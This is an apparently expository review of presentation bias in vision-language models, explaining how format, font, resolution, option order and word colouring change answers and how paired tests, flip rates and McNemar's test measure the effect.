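# Presentation bias in vision-language models: how the format of an input changes the output

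## What presentation bias is and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Presentation bias is a systematic change in the model's output caused by how the content appears, while the content stays the same. The colour of a word, the lighting of a product photograph or the letters in front of a list of answer options can cause this bias. It matters most where companies use VLMs to recommend products or sort job applications, because those choices should depend on the product or the applicant.

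In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, for example, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took a picture of a robot at work and made a copy with a slightly different exposure. To a person, the two look nearly identical. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, the same question about each. Its reasoning began with the same words both times, then continued with "a new task" for one picture and "another task" for the other, and ended in different predictions of the robot's action.

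One pair like this proves little, because the model might have answered differently on two runs with the same file, and a single case cannot show whether brighter pictures shift answers in a particular direction.

### How a picture reaches the answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, which Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe briefly in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*. The vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small patch. The projector, which may be a single linear layer or a small neural network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model receives the image as these mapped vectors, called visual tokens. Some models also merge tokens at this stage to save computation.

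The language model takes the text tokens and the visual tokens as one sequence:

X_in = [X_t ; X_v,proj]

Here X_t denotes the text tokens, X_v,proj denotes the projected visual tokens, and the semicolon means the two are joined end to end. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

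No part of this chain is specifically designed to separate what a picture means from how it looks. The same word in green and in black has different pixel values, so the encoder produces different vectors for the two versions. Changing the resolution alters the detail in each patch and, in many models, the number of visual tokens. Order also matters because the language model's computation depends on each token's position, so swapping two photographs changes the input even if the tokens within each photograph stay the same. Training may teach a model to ignore such differences, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

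Whether a difference gets as far as the answer depends partly on how close the call was. *TIVS* (2026), a study of what happens when researchers alter the visual tokens directly, gives an inequality for this. Take a yes/no question and let m₀ be the margin by which "yes" leads "no" for the original image (negative if "no" leads). Let Z be the visual features, T(Z) the altered ones and m_T the new margin. If the margin can change no faster than some rate L as the features change, then

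|m_T − m₀| ≤ L · ‖T(Z) − Z‖

and the answer cannot flip as long as |m₀| is larger than the right-hand side. Nobody usually knows L for a real model, so the inequality is more of a guide to where to look than a guarantee. It does fit what researchers find. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports on models that received the same answer options in different orders, and flips gathered on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probability. The size of that gap separated flipping from stable questions with a median score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the uncertainty causes the flips remains open.

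In longer answers, the two most likely candidates for the next token can be nearly tied at any point. Jung and colleagues compared the text that models wrote for original and altered images and identified the tokens where the two versions diverged. At 93.0% of those tokens, the top two candidates differed in probability by less than 0.3, compared with 11.7% of other tokens. Because each token becomes input for the next, a harmless difference between "a" and "another" can lead to a different conclusion some sentences later.

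### A definition, and what counts as the same content

Let c be some content, r a rendering (a way of turning the content into an input) and f the model, so that f(r(c)) is the output. Many models choose tokens partly at random, so f(r(c)) is better treated as a probability distribution over outputs than as one fixed answer. For two renderings of the same content, r₁ and r₂, presentation bias is a systematic, repeatable difference between the distributions f(r₁(c)) and f(r₂(c)).

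For a particular answer a, the average difference over many pieces of content is

B(a) = mean over c of [ P(f(r₁(c)) = a) − P(f(r₂(c)) = a) ]

A positive B(a) means that rendering r₁ shifts answers towards a. But B(a) can be zero for every answer even when the rendering affects the model's answers to many questions, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the mean. Much of the method below addresses this possibility.

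The definition applies only if c has stayed the same, and whether it has depends on the task. The colour of a review's words is presentation if the task is to judge whether the review is favourable, but it is content if the task is to say which word is red. It is harder to be sure that c has stayed the same in photographs, because brightening a picture far enough removes detail from its lightest areas.

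Preferring one rendering of the same content isn't necessarily a mistake, because that rendering may be easier to use. Comparing models with people helps show whether ease of use explains the preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models that grade written answers, without images, and found that four out of five strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are limited evidence, but the gap is wide enough that readability alone probably doesn't fully explain the models' preference.

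Social bias, by contrast, is a systematic difference in output that comes from the social group a person belongs to or appears to belong to. In the notation above, the group is part of c, and a test for social bias changes it while leaving r alone, for example by swapping only the face in an application. Some effects could count as either kind of bias. *StylisticBias* (2026) kept a person's identity fixed and varied one visible attribute at a time, and the strongest effects on six models' social judgements came from attributes such as fashion, facial hair and makeup. Clothes are easy to change, as formatting is, but they also signal class, and the models' judgements of socioeconomic status were among those that changed most.

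### Other names, and another use of this one

Researchers use different terms for these biases. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, call the effects of recolouring or fading words visual styling biases. Rosenthal and colleagues write about biases in prompt formatting, meaning the labels and punctuation around answer options. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, use "framing" for a change in the type of question, such as from open-ended to yes/no, and distinguish it from paraphrase and from the order of options within one type. Framing does not quite fit the definition of presentation bias, because a yes/no question usually names a candidate answer, unlike an open-ended one.

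The term "presentation bias" was used earlier in research on search engines and recommender systems. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims define it as bias in users' clicks caused by a result's position rather than its relevance. On a search engine they ran for academic articles, users clicked on the fifth result for only about 5% of queries. When the fiftieth result was moved to first or second place, users clicked on it more often than that.

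Later authors widened the term. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) applies it to any data that a system can collect only on the items it showed, and treats position bias as a subclass. *Counterfactual Augmentation for Multimodal Learning Under Presentation Bias* (Lin, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email program that sorts messages into important and unimportant. People mostly respond to the messages marked important, so a new version trained on those responses inherits the old version's classifications. In this older sense, presentation affects how people respond and so biases the training data, whereas in a VLM it changes the model's output directly.

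### What a changed score can mean

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of questions in one format and 70% in another. The drop could have at least three different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

In a reading failure, the model cannot extract the content from the new format, for example because the text is too small or too faint. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by asking each model to copy out the text in the image. Its main analysis includes only the questions for which the model copied every letter and digit correctly. The check is good but not conclusive, because a model that can read the text when copying is its only task may still misread it in the separate run in which it solves the problem.

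Format can also cause a directional shift, in which the model can still read the content but the format pushes its answers in one direction. For example, a model may favour "yes", option A or the brighter of two photographs. In experiments by Ide and colleagues, colouring favourable words green made sentiment labels more positive.

The third possibility, a reply-format failure, has nothing to do with the image. Benchmarks with automatic scoring expect an answer in a set form, such as a single letter, and many count anything else as wrong, so a model can lose the point for a right answer in the wrong form. Rosenthal and colleagues track this with coverage, the share of replies that belong to the permitted set of labels. For LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, two older open models, coverage fell to 0% when the options were labelled with numbers. Accuracy must then be zero too, whatever the models extracted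 from the pictures. Anyone who looked only at accuracy could mistake this for a collapse in visual ability.

### Prior knowledge and added content

Some well-known VLM errors resemble presentation bias but seem to come from prior knowledge instead. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, a third leg to a bird or an extra row to a game board. They then asked five leading models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes, legs or rows. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but their mean accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the number in the familiar version. This pattern suggests that the models relied on prior knowledge, because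 errors from poor counting alone would be more widely scattered.

Presentation bias is a change in output when the content stays the same, whereas Vo and colleagues changed the content and found that the output stayed the same. Still, two of their controls come close to presentation tests. They showed every altered picture at three resolutions, which made little difference. They also blanked out the background, so that the logo no longer sat on a shoe, and accuracy rose by 21.09 points. This left the stripes unchanged but removed clues to which familiar object was shown. Changing how something appears can evidently affect the output by strengthening or weakening the influence of a prior, and researchers need to account for that when they explain the results of a presentation experiment.

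Running a model without the image is one way to expose such a pull. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a caption about women playing a game on a beach, with the name of the game left blank. The text suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers counted a case as language bias only if the model gave a wrong word from the text alone and kept it after receiving the picture. In such cases, four VLMs could still confirm that the correct answer was in the image 64% to 93% of the time, but they rejected the misleading alternative only 16% to 30% of the time. Poor reading of the picture therefore cannot account for much of the language bias.

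Adding material to an input, even an irrelevant number or sentence, is also different from changing its presentation, because the comparison is then between c and c plus something else rather than between two renderings of c. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions for eight large language models. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, although individual questions became easier or harder. The distinction between presentation and added content matters when reading published flip rates. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested small changes to images on a multiple-choice benchmark and treated all of them as preserving meaning. Shifting or cropping the picture changed the answer at least once for about 16% to 17% of images. Text laid over the picture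 did so for 23.9%, the highest figure for any single kind of change, but that text is new content even when it is irrelevant.

### The older work on shape and texture

Researchers who studied image classifiers had already asked which features of a picture decide the answer. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a set of 1,280 images in which shape and surface disagree, such as the outline of an elephant with the texture of a bottle. The measure they used is the shape bias:

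shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People choose the shape in 96% of such decisions. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, did so in 22%.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave these images to a range of VLMs as multiple-choice questions and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision encoder inside many of those models, has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Most of the VLMs were above that, which suggests that the language model influences which cue the VLM follows. The researchers could also move the shape bias to as low as 49% or as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, without much loss of accuracy.

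An image of an elephant with the surface of a bottle contains evidence for both answers, so answering "bottle" is not clearly an error. Because the image is not just another rendering of an ordinary elephant, shape bias does not measure presentation bias as defined here. But the experiments showed that surface appearance can determine what a model reports, and that the text of the prompt can change how much the surface affects the answer.

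### Paired tests and flip rates

The basic tool for measuring presentation bias proper is the paired test, in which researchers give the model the same content in two or more presentations and compare the outputs item by item. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes between presentations.

*TIVS* sets out how the flip rate relates to accuracy. Call an answer lost if it was right in format A and is wrong in format B, and gained if it went from wrong to right. For M questions,

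M × (change in accuracy) = gained − lost

and, if every question has only two possible answers,

M × (flip rate) = gained + lost

When a question has more than two options, the model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which increases the number of flips without changing accuracy.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 yes/no questions in format A and again in format B, and gets 160 right each time. Accuracy is 80% in both formats, so a table of scores would show no effect. But between format A and format B, 15 answers change from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Thirty of the 200 answers have changed, so the flip rate is 15%.

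Some of those answers might have flipped even if the format had stayed the same. Researchers can estimate how many by running format A twice and counting the answers that differ. If 4% differ, they can attribute the remaining 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points, or 22 questions, to the format. It also helps to repeat format B, because a harder format can make the model's answers less certain and therefore more variable. Some researchers, including Rosenthal and colleagues, try to avoid the problem by making the model always choose the most likely token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the output of models that run on a company's servers can still vary slightly between calls.

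Simple subtraction is only an approximation, since a random flip and a format flip can fall on the same question. For a more thorough correction, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question with the irrelevant text and 20 without it. They used the replies without it to simulate the average change per question that would appear if the text had no effect, then subtracted that from the observed change. They describe the result as a correction for the noise floor, not as an unbiased estimate. Noise can also easily be mistaken for a finding. In their data, a model's uncertainty on a question at first seemed strongly correlated with the size of the change, but the correlation fell to 0.21 when they used separate samples to measure the two.

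The share of answers that change depends just as much on the number of presentations, since each added variant is another chance to flip. Jung and colleagues report that small exposure shifts changed the answer on 9.6% of a set of reasoning questions for GPT-5.5 and on 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, two strong models from 2026. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how many altered copies of each image were tested. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that no single kind of change flipped the answer on as many as 24% of images, but 37.6% flipped under at least one of them. Noise builds up in the same way. If identical reruns differed from the original answer 4% of the time, independently on each run, then 15 reruns would produce at least one different answer on 46% of questions (1 − 0.96¹⁵). In practice, the true figure is lower because random flips cluster on the uncertain questions,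 but the baseline still needs as many reruns as the test has variants.

A low flip rate does not prove that a model answers correctly. As *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out, if the model gives the same wrong answer when the presentation changes, that does not count as a flip.

### Testing for a direction

Now let the invented model lose 25 answers and gain 5. The flip rate is 15% as before, and so is the excess over reruns, but accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, asks whether a split as uneven as 25 to 5 could easily be luck. It ignores the 170 questions on which nothing changed and computes

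(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (25 − 5)² / 30 ≈ 13.3

If losses and gains were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 13.3 about three times in 10,000. Random flips between identical runs produce as many losses as gains on average, so the test needs no separate correction for them. The test assumes that the questions are independent, which is not true of ten questions about the same photograph.

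| | Balanced case | One-sided case |
|---|---|---|
| Right in format A | 160 | 160 |
| Lost | 15 | 25 |
| Gained | 15 | 5 |
| Right in format B | 160 | 140 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Excess over a 4% rerun rate | 11 points | 11 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 13.3 |

The zero in the balanced column means that format B did not change overall accuracy, but it could still have shifted the model's answers very strongly in one direction. Suppose the correct answer was "yes" for all 15 lost questions and "no" for all 15 gained ones. Then all 30 flips went from "yes" to "no". Running McNemar's test on the answers rather than on their correctness gives (30 − 0)² / 30 = 30. A study that reports only accuracy, or even accuracy with gains and losses, would miss this directional shift of 15 points.

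### Order reversal

When a model chooses between items shown side by side, their order can affect its choice, and this effect can be mistaken for a preference between the items. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Radlinski and Joachims report an early use of swapping with people, in which the experimenters switched the top two results of Google searches before showing them. In 36 of the swapped cases, the lower result was the more relevant one. Users clicked on it 9 times and on the less relevant result above it 12 times.

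The usual measure for a model is the choice probability, the share of comparisons in which it picks a given option. Suppose a model picks an edited photograph over the original in 70% of comparisons when the edited one comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is the better estimate of the editing's effect, which is 10 points above the 50% expected if the model had no preference. The order moves the rate about 10 points above or below that average. Testing only the first arrangement would make the editing effect look like 20 points, twice as large.

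*Judging the Judges* also averaged each formatting preference over both answer orders, so that a tendency to pick the first answer could not produce the preference. The position effect was very small, at most 0.04, on a scale where four models' preference for formatting ran from 0.40 to 0.76. For questions with several options, Rosenthal and colleagues use circular evaluation, which rotates the options so that each takes every position in turn. Averaging over orders stops position from favouring one option over another in the results, but it does not remove the model's sensitivity to position. A person who sends a single request still gets whatever answer its order produces.

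## The same text given as characters or as a picture

A student can paste a maths problem into a chatbot or upload a screenshot of it. Content is easiest to hold fixed in this case, because software can draw any typed question as an image without altering a character. But only the image has to pass through the VLM's vision encoder and projector before it reaches the language model.

### One question in three forms

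REST, the benchmark built by van Sprang and colleagues, draws on three existing collections: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). Each question appears in three forms. The text form gives the whole question as typed text, and the image form gives it as a picture of black letters on white at 200 dots per inch. In the mixed form, a multiple-choice item has its question as an image and its options as text, while a word problem has its story as an image and its final question as text. All three prompts include an instruction to reason step by step.

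The researchers left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained LaTeX, the code for mathematical notation, because these are harder to transcribe. Their main results cover only the questions that a model had transcribed correctly.

They score consistency in two ways. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in all three forms. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) covers only the questions that the model can solve in at least one form:

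CFR = (right in at least one form − right in all three) / (right in at least one form)

Phi-4, a small open model, solved 85.9% of the GSM-Symbolic problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three. It solved the remaining 49.2% in only one or two forms, so its CFR on GSM-Symbolic is 49.2 / 85.9, or 57.3%.

The table gives percentages for six of the 15 models. RER and CFR are averages over all of REST, which also includes a set of new algebra puzzles. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM-Symbolic.

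| Model | RER | CFR | Typed | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 54.5 |

Across all 15 models, RER ran from 6.6% to 90.7%. The bottom of that range is weak evidence about format, because random guessing would be about as inconsistent. A model that guessed among four options would be right at least once in three tries 57.8% of the time and right all three times 1.6% of the time, which gives a CFR of 97%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the least consistent model, has a CFR of 98%.

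GPT-5-mini, a capable model, failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another. Some of these failures may be due to variation between runs, since users cannot turn off the randomness in how GPT-5-mini chooses tokens.

### When the model can read the picture

Reading failures explain little of the inconsistency in REST. Counting the misread questions as well lowered RER by 1.6 points at most.

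Another possible explanation is that models had already seen the typed versions of these well-known questions in training. The algebra puzzles test this. Van Sprang and colleagues generated 150 of them, with clues such as 2A + B = 15, using only digits, five letters and basic operators. Gemma-3-12B solved 84.0% of the typed puzzles and 76.0% of the pictured ones, but InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% of the typed puzzles and 33.3% of the pictured ones. Nine models did better with text and six with pictures. The researchers conclude that models are inherently better with text, which seems too strong for a nine-to-six split. Still, the inconsistency between formats clearly persists on new questions.

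Telling a model to transcribe the picture and then solve the problem had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score on GSM-Symbolic by 9.1 points but cut InternVL3-2B's score on the puzzles from 33.3% to 9.3%.

Some newer and larger models still do worse when text is given as a picture. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave over 30 models 1,500 questions both as typed text and as pictures of that text. Some questions also included a photograph or diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points when the text became a picture, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. Larger models did not always lose less. For example, a version of InternVL3.5 with 241 billion parameters lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with about 7 billion, lost 0.3.

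### The embedding explanation

If a model can copy out the words in a picture, why does it answer differently? One hypothesis is that the picture and the typed words end up too far apart in the model's internal representation. Van Sprang and colleagues looked for a link between this distance and consistency. They took 1,000 labelled photographs and gave the open models each object as a photograph, as a picture of its written name and as a typed name. At each layer of the model they averaged the vectors of an item's tokens and compared the averages by cosine similarity:

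sim(I, T) = (ī · t̄) / (‖ī‖ ‖t̄‖)

Here ī is the average vector for the picture and t̄ is the average vector for the typed name. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For every picture, the researchers checked whether the most similar typed name was the correct one. A model's similarity score is the share of pictures matched correctly at its best layer. Models with higher scores tended to have a higher RER.

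This correlation comes from about a dozen models, which differ in much more than the alignment of their vectors. Better training could make a model match pictures to names more often and also answer more consistently, without the first causing the second. The same study gives this explanation some support, because models with high scores on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, also tended to score well on REST. The similarity test also used single objects and their names, which are very different from exam questions. To settle the matter, Van Sprang and colleagues suggest training a model so that its picture and text representations move closer together, then checking whether RER rises.

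*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that every model tested did worse when questions were given as pictures. It proposes that training may align the meaning of pictures and words without ensuring that pictured words trigger the same reasoning as typed ones. If so, a model could represent a pictured problem correctly and still fail to solve it.

### Missing steps in maths answers

The best evidence for that view comes from Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They gave seven models questions from seven benchmarks in five input modes:

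- everything typed
- everything in one picture
- a typed instruction with the question in a picture
- a picture, with a request to transcribe it and then answer in the same reply
- a picture to transcribe in one run, followed by a second run on the transcript alone

The largest losses came on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of them when they were typed and 30.7% when they were pictures. The only other model to lose more than 60 points in either of the modes without transcription was Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It scored 95.1% on typed problems and 94.9% with everything in a picture, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the question was a picture. It could read the pictures, so the drop was probably due to how it responded to that particular prompt. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B lost nothing with everything in a picture, but GPT-5.2 fell from 95.8% to 85.1% when only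 the question was a picture.

Qwen3-VL-8B's transcripts show that it could read the problems too. It scored 94.8% when it copied out the text in one run and solved the problem from that transcript in the next, but only 18.0% when it did both in one reply.

Sun and colleagues then classified 4,195 wrong answers from all the models. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories and human annotators reviewed them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on typed questions and 16.7% on pictured ones, while the share of errors in recalling facts hardly changed. On GSM8K, replies to pictured problems were also much shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters for a typed problem and 32 for a pictured one, so it mostly gave an answer with no working. Sun and colleagues conclude that this loss of step-by-step reasoning is the main problem.

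The case is convincing for Qwen3-VL-8B but weaker for Pixtral-12B, whose replies shrank from 115 characters to 23 while its accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. Pixtral also scored 55.1% on its own transcripts of the same problems, so the 3.8% for typed problems can't be a fair measure of its maths ability. Reply-format failures are a likely cause of the low score, since incomplete or missing answers made up 26.0% of all errors in the study and wrongly formatted answers another 12.5%.

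The explanation would also account for the different results in REST, where the prompts explicitly asked for steps in every form and most of the stronger models lost only a point or two on word problems shown as pictures. The two studies used mostly different models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Training on the model's own solutions

If the model does worse on pictured problems because it leaves out steps, training it to write them should help. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's solutions to typed GSM8K training problems, paired each solution with a picture of its problem and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They mixed in typed examples to preserve its performance on text. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on pictured problems and rose slightly, to 94.1%, on typed ones.

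They achieved this by training only the language model and keeping the vision encoder frozen. Training only the encoder gave 85.3%. The frozen encoder's output must therefore have contained nearly everything the model needed to solve the problems, which is hard to reconcile with a reading failure. The result also shows that the encoder does not have to produce vectors closer to those of typed words. The embedding explanation could still be right, because the training may have brought the representations of pictured and typed words closer together inside the language model, where van Sprang and colleagues also measured similarity.

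It is less clear how well the remedy transfers to other questions. After the training on maths, the gap on MMLU shrank from 7.4 points to 2.8, but more of that change came from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy on typed questions than from a 1.7-point rise on pictured ones. On ARC, accuracy on pictured questions rose by 0.9 points.

### Real pages

Rendered questions look unlike most documents, which Sun and colleagues suspected was part of the problem, so they also used pages from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia. On questions about papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with typed text and 77.3% with page images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30.5% and 64.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the resemblance between real pages and the documents in the models' training data.

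Results in the paper's own appendix suggest that the realistic look of the pages explains little of the gain from using images. On the full set of questions about papers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36% from typed text, 66% to 68% from images of the real pages, and 65% to 66% from plain images of the text. The poor result with long typed text is therefore what needs explaining. On Wikipedia, however, five of six models did worse when everything was in an image. GPT-5.2 dropped from 97.5% to 71.7%, although this test had only 100 questions.

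### Do fonts matter?

The two groups' findings on fonts appear to contradict each other. Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font in REST+, an extension of their benchmark that shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten pictures. Nine of these combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured text. Sun and colleagues report that font alone can change accuracy by up to 47 points, and they say this contradicts the earlier result. Tests by Liu and colleagues help resolve the disagreement.

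| Study | Fonts | Misread questions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Sprang and colleagues | DejaVu Sans, Courier New, a cursive font | Excluded in the main results | Within 2 points for most models, 5.3 at most |
| Sun and colleagues | Noto Sans Math, DejaVu Sans Mono, Priestacy (handwriting) | Included | Small for the monospaced font, up to 47 points overall |
| Liu and colleagues | Arial, Times New Roman, Cambria, Brush Script (handwriting) | Included | Small for standard fonts, 4 points on MMLU for Brush Script with Qwen3-VL-8B |

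The choice of fonts is a better explanation for the differing results than the choice of metric. All three groups found that ordinary printed fonts give similar results, and the heavy losses in Sun and colleagues' tests came from imitation handwriting. The cursive font in REST+ was evidently much easier for the models. Even with misread questions included, every model's accuracy with it was within about 2 points of its accuracy with DejaVu Sans. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy, while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. That can't be the reason, because van Sprang and colleagues also report accuracy for each font.

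The size of the font effect also depends on whether misread questions are counted. With all questions included, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7% with DejaVu Sans and 76.3% with Courier New. Among questions it had transcribed correctly, the scores were 84.3% and 83.2%, so most of the apparent font effect came from misreading the text. The same may be true of the handwriting font, especially in maths, where one misread digit can make the answer wrong. The 47-point difference is also the largest among many pairings of model and benchmark.

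So there is little real disagreement. A font that is hard to read can lower a model's score by many points, but there is little sign that fonts affect answers once the model has read the text correctly. Checking transcriptions of the handwritten versions would show whether any of the 47-point loss remains when the model reads the text correctly.

### Resolution, visual tokens and colour

Much of the effect of resolution also comes from misreading the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 57.4% of questions correctly at 50 DPI and 94.3% at 200 DPI, and its answer accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.8%. Among the questions it copied correctly, answer accuracy rose only from 82.1% to 83.6%. GPT-5-mini still gained 3.5 points when only correctly copied questions were counted. Counting only these questions may understate the effect of resolution, because the questions a model can still copy at 50 DPI could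 well be the shorter and easier ones.

Sharper pictures also produce more visual tokens in many models, but in the data from van Sprang and colleagues, accuracy did not simply rise with token count. Between 50 and 200 DPI, Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 106 visual tokens per question to 978, while its accuracy on correctly read questions stayed at about 82%. InternVL3-14B used between 1,600 and 1,700 tokens at every resolution, yet its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the only model that did better with pictures while using fewer tokens than the typed version, which took 142.

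Models may score higher on red text than on black, but the evidence is not solid. In REST+, 13 of the 15 models did so. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, and the same questions were red for every model. If those 180 or so questions happened to be easier, all the models would tend to score higher on red. With so few questions, each colour's score also has a standard error of about 3 points. *Optical Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.1 did best with red text and worst with green when the pictures contained steps of reasoning about hard science questions. Comparing the same questions in red and in black would be a much better test.

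### Learning from pictures or from descriptions

The effect extends beyond pictures of text. Van Sprang and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about chess positions, such as whether a bishop could capture a pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly from a written description of the board, 94.0% from a diagram and 61.5% from a photograph.

Those questions have right answers, and a photograph of a chessboard is harder to read than a diagram. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) used questions with no right answer in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*. They showed Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o models a few toy objects, either in photographs or in descriptions such as "a red cube", and tested how the models generalised. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. Answering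 "dax" means generalising by shape, and answering "fep" means generalising by colour.

The models leaned towards shape overall, as people do. In both tasks that involved naming categories, all three relied on shape more with photographs than with descriptions. In a third task, the models had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Gemini again relied on shape more with photographs, but Claude and GPT-4o relied on it more with descriptions. This reversal was statistically significant only for Claude.

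A photograph of a red cube and the words "a red cube" differ slightly in content, since the photograph also shows the angle and the lighting. Changing the word order is a cleaner test. The models relied more on shape when a description gave the shape before the colour than when it gave the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be treating word order as a hint, because people tend to mention what matters and sometimes put the most useful adjective first. A photograph shows colour and shape together and gives no such hint. They have not tested this explanation.

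## Coloured, faded and highlighted words

Recolouring a whole text seems to make little difference to a model's answers, but real documents usually have only some words coloured or highlighted. Styled words stand out, so the choice of which ones to style could favour one answer. Ide and colleagues tested this on four open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call their images Stealth Visual Prompts, because people can see the styling but would take it for ordinary formatting.

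### Thirty-seven versions of a sentence

Their main test uses sentences that mix praise and criticism, such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". The researchers generated 100 short sentences by inserting positive and negative words from a fixed list into templates, then drew each sentence in 37 versions. One version is all in black text. In the other 36, either the positive or the negative words appear in one of six hues (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta) at one of three intensities. The font and the position of every word stay the same.

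The model labels each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and these labels count as +1, 0 and −1. The sentiment bias of a colour condition c is

B_c = mean score in condition c − mean score in all-black text

Suppose a model labels ten sentences in black text and calls four positive, three neutral and three negative. The mean score is (4 − 3) / 10 = 0.1. With the positive words in green, it calls six positive, two neutral and two negative, so the mean rises to 0.4 and B_c is +0.3. Because B_c is an average, shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

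Qwen2-VL-7B's ratings shifted by an average of +0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and by −0.48 when the negative words were red. Over 100 sentences, +0.42 is a net 42 steps up the scale. That could mean that 42 sentences moved one step from neutral to positive, that 21 moved two steps from negative to positive, or a mixture.

| Model | Highest B_c, short sentences | Lowest B_c, short sentences | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
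|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The range is the highest B_c minus the lowest. The black baseline cancels, so the range equals the difference between the mean scores in the most and least favourable colourings. It could be as large as 2.

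### How much of the range could be chance

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest B_c across 36 conditions, so it would be above zero even if the effect of colour had no consistent direction. If every colouring moved 10 of the 100 sentences one step up or down at random, B_c would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The highest and lowest of 36 independent draws are typically a little over four standard deviations apart, so the range would be roughly 0.13, which is as large as the range for LLaVA-Vicuna-7B.

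If all 100 sentences moved one step at random, the range would be about 0.42, less than half of Qwen2-VL-7B's 0.90. The sentences share templates and words, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests. Chance could therefore produce a somewhat larger range, but it seems unlikely to produce 0.90. For both Qwen2-VL-7B and IDEFICS2-8B, stronger intensities also tended to produce larger shifts, which random flips wouldn't do.

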